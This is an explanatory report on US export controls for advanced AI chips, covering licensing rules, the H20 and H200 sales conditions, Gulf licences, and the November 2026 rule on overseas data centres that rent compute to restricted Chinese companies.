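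Partner governments objected to their places in the tiers. Seventeen of the 27 EU members were in Tier 2, even though the EU is a single market where cloud providers serve customers across borders. Nvidia and other companies argued that the rule would hold back American sales and push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. They also objected to its complexity, as the Trump administration later did. The exception for small orders weakens the complaint about paperwork, since few universities or ordinary companies buy 1,700 H100s in a year. But it does not help a Tier 2 government that wanted a national AI industry without the US government deciding its size.

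BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, records that the department promised one regulation to rescind the rule and another to replace it. Hawkins reports that officials drafted a replacement twice but did not issue it. For 18 months, the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations while BIS treated it as if it had been rescinded.

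### The disputed gap in the headquarters rule

The doubt about the headquarters rule arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the stronger chips (3A090.a) from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, making it part of the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it did not mention the part about restricted companies.

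Some exporters and officials concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could now buy the best American chips without a licence. Oddly, under this reading the subsidiary would still have needed a licence for the weaker AI chips in 3A090.b but not for a B200, because the requirement for the weaker chips had stayed in section 744.23.

The argument became public when an anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened", circulated in Washington. BIS responded that Sunday, 31 May. It reasoned in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so its decision not to enforce the later rule covered only chips for companies that were not restricted companies. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement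 of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance applied both to 3A090.a chips and to servers and other products containing them.

Officials and export lawyers disagreed about whether the gap had ever existed. A BIS official told Hawkins that it had not, and that any company that had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence had broken the law. Some other officials and export lawyers privately believed that the requirement took effect only when BIS stated its position that Sunday.

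The text of the regulations supports BIS. The Commerce Department had told GAO that the AI Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished rescinding it, so the regulations contained a licence requirement for these sales throughout. Some companies had also kept applying for licences, including for shipments of Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

But an exporter could reasonably have been misled. BIS had announced without qualification that it would not enforce the rule that contained the requirement, and then said nothing about Chinese subsidiaries for a year. GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the announcement had in effect suspended the rule's licensing requirements, and that it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the decision to have little practical effect, because GAO cannot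 make BIS enforce anything, but thought it added to the confusion.

The anonymous memo also claimed that in spring 2026 BIS had told a company in writing that it needed no licence for such sales. The memo gave no evidence for this more damaging claim, and the BIS official called it false. Asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

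Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries in that year. In Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), one unnamed industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands. A shipment of 100,000 B200s would have the TPP of about 227,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points to a surge in orders from South-East Asia, but the boom in data-centre construction there would have caused a surge anyway. Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales took place.

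Nvidia dismissed the gap as a "social media story". The company could not have used the gap anyway, because BIS had imposed separate requirements on Nvidia and AMD for sales to Chinese customers anywhere. Those requirements did not bind the companies that build the chips into servers, and most customers buy the chips in that form.

BIS's guidance lets "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already have until further notice, but Rosenbaum and Levitt note that it does not define "bona fide". The guidance also refers companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. In *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says this referral may signal stricter enforcement and recommends that exporters review recent sales.

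A similar doubt arose about the foundry rules, which presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a. The worldwide licence requirement for such chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that requirement, TSMC could treat a chip as 3A090.a and still ship it without a licence to a Singapore designer secretly working for a Chinese company.

BIS had written the foundry rules to prevent just this, after Huawei used an intermediary to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC. In a letter published in July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that neither the May guidance nor the June answers dealt with the problem. The BIS official whom Hawkins interviewed also denied that this gap existed.

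### The five-country requirement

The November 2026 rule settled most of these questions by replacing the text that had caused them. It formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including many of its exceptions and its control on model weights. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The new rule restores the destination test for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of these five countries, or to transfer them to a new user there. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there are more likely than usual to end up with someone other than the buyer. Shipments already on their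 way may qualify for a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

Companies are excluded if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud provider can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without waiting for a licence from BIS. The exclusion is a reasonable way to save effort, since US authorities can investigate and punish an American company at home. It also gives American providers an advantage over local, Japanese and European competitors, which have no such exclusion.

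Under the headquarters test, a sale to a buyer with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever the buyer is. In the five countries, buyers with an American parent don't need a licence, while buyers whose parent is neither Chinese nor American need one because of their location.

Smugglers can avoid the five countries by buying through another, such as the Philippines, which is also outside the three country groups. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face new licence requirements, import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

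This approach burdens honest buyers less than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, because buyers in most countries need no licence. But BIS will usually learn that a country has become a route for diversion only after chips have passed through it. How well the approach works therefore depends on how quickly BIS notices and the Secretary acts.

### Companies owned by listed parties

For years, the Entity List applied only to the companies named on it. BIS treated a subsidiary as legally separate from its parent, so a listed company's subsidiary could buy American goods unless BIS had listed it too.

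BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the affiliates rule. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, and did the same for companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users. Listed parties' shares are added together, so a company is covered if two listed companies each own 25% of it, but not if one of them sells one percentage point to an unlisted investor.

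The rule was in force for only six weeks. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as its part of the truce over rare earths.

The one-year suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it by two months, until 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China also announced a two-month extension of its suspension of controls on exports to 16 American companies and organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks between the two countries. The short, matching periods suggest that both governments are keeping the measures available as bargaining tools. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the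 affiliates rule will return in January, and exporters will need ownership records for their customers by then.

The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for advanced AI chips because the headquarters rule already covers some of the same buyers. For example, if a listed Shanghai company owns a subsidiary in Thailand, selling the subsidiary a B200 already requires a licence. The affiliates rule would add a licence requirement for many ordinary goods the subsidiary needs to run a data centre, such as network switches and servers without AI chips. It would also cover companies owned by listed parties from outside Macau and the D:5 countries, which the headquarters rule does not cover.

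### One server, three buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer has built a server with eight B200s, which have a combined TPP of 288,000. None of the buyers is on the Entity List. The table shows whether the manufacturer would need a licence under each set of rules.

| Buyer | 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | June 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | Yes, with presumed denial | Yes, according to BIS; disputed for sales before 31 May 2026 | Yes |
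| Malaysian cloud company | No | No, up to 93 servers a year | No | Yes |
| American company's site in Malaysia | No | No, up to 93 servers a year | No | No, if the seller reports the sale |

The Singapore subsidiary now needs a licence for two separate reasons, its parent company and its location. It would still need one if the delivery moved to Japan, because its parent would be the same.

The Malaysian cloud company needs a licence solely because of its location, even though it has no Chinese owners or customers and wants only one server. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have bought 93 such servers a year within the exception for small orders (26,900,000 ÷ 288,000). The present rule is therefore stricter for a small Malaysian buyer than the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded as too burdensome.

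The American company gets its server without a licence, but the exclusion depends on who owns the site. If the company later sold the site and its servers to the Malaysian cloud company, the sale would need a licence as an in-country transfer, even though the servers would not move.

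## Reviewing an application and setting conditions

A licence applicant asks BIS to approve a stated quantity of a stated item for named parties. BIS can approve all or part of the request, refuse it, or attach conditions on how the buyer uses the goods.

### From filing to decision

Only someone in the United States can apply for a licence to export from there, and the applicant is usually the seller. Foreign companies can apply for licences for reexports and in-country transfers. The applicant files through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and pays no fee. On the form, the applicant names the buyer, any intermediaries, the *ultimate consignee* (the company that will finally receive the goods) and the end user, and gives the item's classification, quantity, value and intended use.

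After registering an application, BIS has nine days to decide it, return it or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If a department doesn't respond in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the committee's chair decides, on average, within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, and further appeals can go to cabinet members and then the president.

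The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Procedures for processing license applications* gives the government 90 calendar days from registration to resolve an application or refer it to the president. The applicant may wait longer, because the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant's answers or checking a buyer abroad does not count toward the 90 days. Before a refusal becomes final, BIS must give its reasons and allow the applicant 20 days to respond.

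Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). If BIS registered the application that day and never paused the review period, the review deadline was 19 March 2026. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

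### What the review policy changes

A presumption of denial works largely by discouraging applications, because few companies prepare one they expect to lose. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review. It estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is far too little time to collect the evidence the new rule requires.

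Under case-by-case review, the departments can weigh the buyer, the quantity and the proposed safeguards, and approve an application in part or with conditions. By May 2026 BIS had approved 75,000 of Nvidia's chips for Tencent, 17% of what Nvidia had requested in its December application. But an exporter cannot work out the result in advance the way it can calculate a chip's TPP. Officials can also become stricter or more lenient without changing the regulations.

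### The H20 and the 15% arrangement

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that it now needed one. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

Three months later the government changed its mind. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured the company they would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to talks with China about rare earths. By late August a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July included no H20 sales to China.

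In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, an unusual condition that also applied to AMD's sales of a comparable chip, the MI308. If quarterly H20 sales had returned to $4.6 billion, Nvidia would have owed $690 million a quarter. The government published no regulation explaining when the money was due or which law allowed it to ask for payment. Because China discouraged purchases, there was little revenue to share.

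Officials defended the reversal by saying that the H20 was outdated and that selling it would keep Chinese developers using American technology. Those reasons support selling the chip without a licence, as Nvidia had done before April. A payment to the Treasury did not reduce any military risk the chip might pose.

### The conditions for selling an H200

The January 2026 H200 rule put the terms of approval into the regulations. An application that does not meet them remains under a presumption of denial. BIS has promised to check the applicant's statements routinely, but most of the information comes from the seller or the buyer. The applicant can also commit to providing the certification before export instead of with the application, so BIS may approve a sale before it has seen all the evidence.

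**Availability in the United States.** BIS limits the rule to products already on sale in the United States and requires the applicant to state how many units it has shipped to American customers. This makes it harder to create a special model for China, but it does not stop a company from keeping an old model in production mainly for China after American customers have moved on to a better one.

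**No harm to American supply.** The applicant certifies that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips beyond normal delivery times, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The condition protects American AI companies from having to compete with Chinese ones for scarce chips.

The company's claim is hard to reconcile with a chip shortage. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related production processes, and both need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. When customers want more than Nvidia can supply, almost any H200 made for China uses production capacity or memory that could have gone into a chip for an American buyer. Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February* reported that Nvidia's finance chief expected supply of its advanced chips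 to remain constrained. BIS would need to see Nvidia's order book and TSMC's production plans to test the claim.

Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there to confirm that the chips' processing power, memory bandwidth, interconnect speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. Without this check, an exporter could ship a more powerful chip labelled as an H200.

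The laboratory can test a sample of the chips, and BIS sets no minimum sample size. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment were stronger than declared, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95%. Testing also cannot prevent someone from swapping the chips afterwards, or show who will use them.

**End-use limits.** The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. But a large technology company can serve both shoppers and the armed forces from the same data centre, which weakens these limits.

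Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD received approvals even though they are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Reuters reported in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Being on that list does not by itself make a company a military end user under the EAR, so the Commerce Department can approve sales to a company the Pentagon has listed.

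**Remote access.** A Chinese cloud provider could rent its chips to a weapons laboratory without moving them from its own building. The applicant must therefore describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It must also list the intended rental customers that are in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

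The conditions also cover what customers make with the chips. A provider must not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. It also needs BIS's permission to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user it has not disclosed. Read literally, this requirement would stop Alibaba from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as it has done with many of its Qwen models. BIS does not discuss published models in the rule.

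A large cloud provider gains and loses customers every day, so a customer list made at the time of the application soon becomes outdated. BIS also depends on the Chinese provider to report customers that the Chinese government might prefer to keep secret. This condition deals with military use more directly than any other, but it is also among the hardest for American officials to verify.

### Working out the 50% cap

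BIS limits exports of each product to China and Macau, measured by total TPP, to 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the product's US launch to the date of the application. Units of the same model have the same TPP, so the exporter can count chips instead.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers when it applies. It can export a total of 500,000 to China, so if it has already exported 200,000, it can export 300,000 more. If it then ships another 200,000 to American customers, the limit rises to 600,000. At the limit, China has one chip for every two in the United States, or a third of the two countries' combined total.

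On the same arithmetic, Nvidia would have needed 890,000 American sales to supply the 445,000 H200s it wanted to send to Tencent alone.

The cap is meant to keep China's supply well below America's, but it applies to each chip model separately, so a buyer can get H200s under Nvidia's allowance and MI325Xs under AMD's. Past American sales also continue to count when the limit is calculated. If Americans bought all of their 1 million H200s before 2026 and then switched to Blackwell chips, every H200 that TSMC made in 2026 could go to China until the total reached 500,000.

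Applications filed close together could also exceed the limit in total if BIS counted only chips already exported. With a limit of 500,000, two applications for 300,000 each would both pass. To prevent this, BIS should routinely subtract approved but unshipped chips from the limit as well.

### The tariff and the ban on charging for licences

TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, but they must be tested in the United States, and case-by-case review covers only exports from there. A chip bound for China must therefore enter the United States first. This allowed the government to charge an import tariff instead of asking for a share of revenue.

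In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on these chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a law on imports that threaten national security. Newsquawk reported that Nvidia had confirmed the tariff applied to the small number of H200s licensed in February. The tariff on a chip with a customs value of $30,000 would be $7,500.

Charging for export licences faces two legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because it depended on the cargo's value rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. A payment of 15% of revenue also depends on value.

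The ban on fees has no exception for applicants who agree to pay, as Nvidia and AMD did. The government could argue that they agreed freely, but a company that cannot sell without a licence has little freedom to refuse. The companies best placed to sue also wanted the licences, which gave them a reason not to.

The tariff has a stronger legal basis because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. However, the president exempted chips imported for American data centres and most other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. A challenger could argue that this makes it an export tax collected at import. Whichever method the government uses, earning money from each sale gives it a reason to approve more sales.

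### How many licences and how many chips

Export licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

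BIS approved 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network. The outlet reports that applicants requested 3,444,160 chips and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%. The approved chips have at least as much TPP as 880,000 H100s, which is about 6% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the approvals for some of the buyers.

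| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier. Tencent and ByteDance doubled their limits by using both suppliers. The AMD approvals in the table add up to 300,000 chips. If all of these are MI325Xs, AMD must have shipped at least 600,000 to American customers to stay within the 50% cap. AMD does not publish unit sales by model, so outsiders can't check whether it met the cap.

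The committee also objected that some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that might be fronts for chip smuggling. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements, and Nvidia said the approved volumes were limited.

Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. BIS marked the approvals "Approved, not shipped" in its tables of 11 May. In July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin notes in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) that Kessler was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

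Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported, without explaining why, that the company had since stopped shipping them. The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, they come to 80,000 chips, or 14% of the roughly 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May.

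Two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gave a much larger figure, saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for China's permission to enter the mainland. Another source in the article said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. At $30,000 a chip, it would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported. It would also exceed all the Nvidia chips BIS had approved by May. BIS may have granted more licences since, or Nvidia may not yet have counted stored chips as sold. Nvidia's sales figure is the better guide, and it suggests deliveries of tens of thousands of H200s by late 2026.

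### Approving a whole data centre

An ordinary licence covers a fixed quantity, which the exporter can usually ship in several batches over four years. A company building a large data centre may need new chips every few months, and the reviewers of each application see only part of the project. Ten applications for 5,000 chips each may look modest, but together they could equip a 50,000-chip cluster.

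In October 2024 BIS began offering data centres *validated end user* status, which means their suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. A data centre outside Macau and the D:5 countries could ask the government to examine its customers, ownership, physical security, cybersecurity and procedures for preventing misuse. Officials could inspect the site and ask the host government for assurances. Approved operators had to keep records and report to BIS. About three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule divided the programme into universal and national versions.

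Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules allow 30 days to resolve a request for this status, compared with 90 for a licence, although an applicant may need months to prepare the evidence. BIS benefits because it can study the whole facility and write lasting obligations into the approval. The operator has a reason to meet them because it will want the next generation of chips.

With validated status, BIS may approve a large amount of computing power before it knows how the operator will behave. Suppose an operator plans to install 40,000 B200s in four equal batches. BIS could license each batch separately and stop after the first 10,000 if it found unauthorised users. Under validated status, the operator might have 30,000 by the time an inspection revealed the problem. BIS could withhold the last 10,000 but would have no simple way to recover the rest.

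BIS can also withdraw the status for reasons unrelated to misuse. Samsung and SK Hynix had long used it to send American equipment to their chip factories in China. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would stop this at the end of the year, and the companies then had to rely on annual licences. Operators may hesitate to spend billions on a data centre if a policy change can cut off its supplies.

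### The Gulf licences

The United States has approved large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia through agreements that combine trade, security and investment. In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati government announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

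American operators received licences first. In September 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, or roughly 19,000 H100s by TPP, to the Emirates. In November it authorised two local companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

Even if each GB300 counts only as much as a B200, 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of 1.26 billion. The AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for either country would have been 790 million over three years. One licence could therefore allow 1.6 times the computing power BIS had planned for an entire country, not counting the exceptions for small orders and trusted companies.

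The department made the November approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish them in full. G42 had already sold its investments in Chinese companies and begun removing Huawei equipment under American pressure. In July 2026, BIS went further by giving G42 licence-free access.

Investment terms do not make the chips more secure. Spending a billion dollars on a data centre in Texas does not help BIS find out who is using one in Abu Dhabi. If officials accept investment in exchange for looser security, they are selling the licence, much as they did with the H20. The security terms therefore need to be strong enough to justify approval without the investment. People outside the government can judge whether the terms meet that standard only if BIS publishes at least their main points.

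## Licensing overseas data centres that rent to restricted companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a B200 could rent one from a data centre in another country, and US export law rarely prevented this. BIS now requires a licence for the chips in an overseas data centre if it gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 757 H100s or 333 B200s.

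### Why renting was lawful

The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Indonesia, only its own program and results cross a border, so the provider has not sent the company a controlled item.

BIS accepted this reasoning in January 2009 in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how its rules apply. It concluded that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly let foreign customers use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

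The 2009 opinion mattered far more after October 2022, when BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them.

BIS could have restricted some rentals without changing its opinion. Tan points out that it had the authority to include conditions about cloud customers in its chip licences, but had not historically done so. BIS could not have used this authority to restrict the best-known rentals, because chip sales to cloud companies in Indonesia, Japan and Norway did not need a licence.

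There were also reasons to leave rentals alone. Tan suggests that cloud access may let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, and that threatening to cut it off is useful in negotiations, though the US can carry out the threat only once. But it is hard to justify refusing a company a chip while letting it use the same chip over a network.

### The known rentals

INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up with access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, used them to train AI systems for finance and science, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tan cites. Tencent's contract with a Japanese provider covered 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, which suggests a commitment of several years. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese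 entities had sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented chips in Norway from the British cloud company Nscale. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) traces the details to a loan agreement in Nscale's stock-market filings. The $105 million loan financed 2,304 B200s at a data centre in Glomfjord, and the agreement names a cloud contract with a Singapore company, Spring. Neither the agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. The *Financial Times* identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that it accounted for nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025.

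Under the headquarters test, Spring is a restricted company because its parent is in Beijing. The contract showed only a British provider, a Norwegian building and a Singaporean customer.

Nscale has since agreed to larger rentals. Its contracts with Chinese customers are worth about $3 billion, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the deals are at different stages. Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, and ByteDance's leases cover Iceland as well as Norway.

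### Which chips and rentals the rule covers

The November 2026 rule keeps the part of the old opinion under which renting out computing power is not in itself an export. BIS instead controls the chips, through a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides restricted companies with more than the permitted amount of compute.

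The control covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, related products that contain such chips, and associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. Nvidia's H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds, so a data centre equipped only with H20s appears to be outside the control, even though about 5,070 of them have the same combined TPP as 757 H100s.

The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS now requires a licence for Malaysia and four other countries, but not for American companies equipping their own sites there. That exclusion does not extend to the data-centre control, so an American cloud provider would need a licence to rent ByteDance 1,000 B200s in Malaysia. The rule does not cover rentals from data centres inside the United States, because delivering a chip there is not an export.

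The supplier's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 500 servers to a new Japanese cloud company whose only announced customer is Tencent, it cannot defend itself by saying that nobody told it what the servers were for. It would have a good defence if the cloud company had hidden the Tencent contract behind a plausible list of Japanese customers.

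The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule covers both direct and indirect access "to or for" a restricted company. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting to a reseller in Dubai that it knows will pass the capacity on to a company in Beijing.

A licence is required when the access exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips concerned. This threshold limits the rate of calculation, not the total amount. A tenant with 700 H100s for a year is below the threshold but can do more than 300 times as much arithmetic as a tenant with 800 H100s for one day, which is above it.

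BIS's explanation is unclear about whether an operator should count each restricted tenant's chips separately or add them together. It refers to compute for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. If the threshold applied to each tenant, ten unrelated Chinese tenants could each have 333 B200s in the same building. A cautious operator should add together the chips of all its restricted tenants until BIS settles the question.

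**Linked data centres.** The operator must also add up the chips in linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this clause, an operator could put 300 B200s in each of ten neighbouring buildings and connect them into one cluster of 3,000.

**Later changes of use.** An operator that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a licence if it later uses them to provide restricted companies with more than the permitted amount of computing power. BIS can require the licence because this change of use counts as an in-country transfer. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must obtain the licence, even if they bought the chips second-hand.

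**The new control has no minimum for American content.** US rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed countries. Suppose a German company builds a ready-made $20 million data-centre module containing $4 million of American chips. The American content is 20%, so the exemption would normally apply. Under the new control, BIS looks at the chips inside rather than the module as a whole, and the manufacturer cannot use the exemption if it knows of a prohibited rental.

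BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

**Review.** BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes that it will deny a licence to send a B200 to China. Chinese companies may therefore have a better chance of renting a B200 than of buying one. This makes some sense, because a provider in Norway can disconnect a tenant, while BIS cannot recover a chip from Shanghai.

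### The deadline for existing rentals

Data centres that were already providing more than the permitted amount before the rule was published on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. An operator without a licence by then will "face future export restrictions".

BIS uses the operator's need for more chips to put pressure on it because the existing chips are already in the data centre and renting them out is not an export. This penalty gives an operator that plans to expand every year much to lose, while one that has all the chips it wants has less reason to comply, although it may still need spare parts and software.

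The deadline is also tight. An operator must have the licence by 17 February, but the government normally has 90 days to resolve an application, so an operator that applies on 10 December could still be waiting on 10 March. BIS should let operators that apply on time continue while it considers their applications, because otherwise whether they can continue after the deadline will depend partly on how quickly its staff work.

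Many of these rentals were meant to last much longer. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. A provider that cannot get a licence may have to break such a contract, and its loans may depend on the income from that contract.

One affected operator, Nscale, must apply for a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nscale is also preparing to sell shares in New York at a planned valuation of $35 billion.

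BIS is accepting public comments on the interim final rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing rentals. It can amend the rule after reading them, but operators cannot count on a change before that deadline.

### What 12 million TPP can do

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips a data centre can provide without a licence:

- **H100:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.9, so the limit is 757 chips.
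- **B200:** 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so the limit is 333 chips.

Providers usually rent out whole servers with eight chips each. A data centre can therefore provide 94 H100 servers or 41 B200 servers before it needs a licence. The limit is less than half of what one buyer could have imported in a year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders.

The number of operations a tenant can perform limits how large a model it can train. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second (12,000,000 ÷ 16). If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the tenant could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

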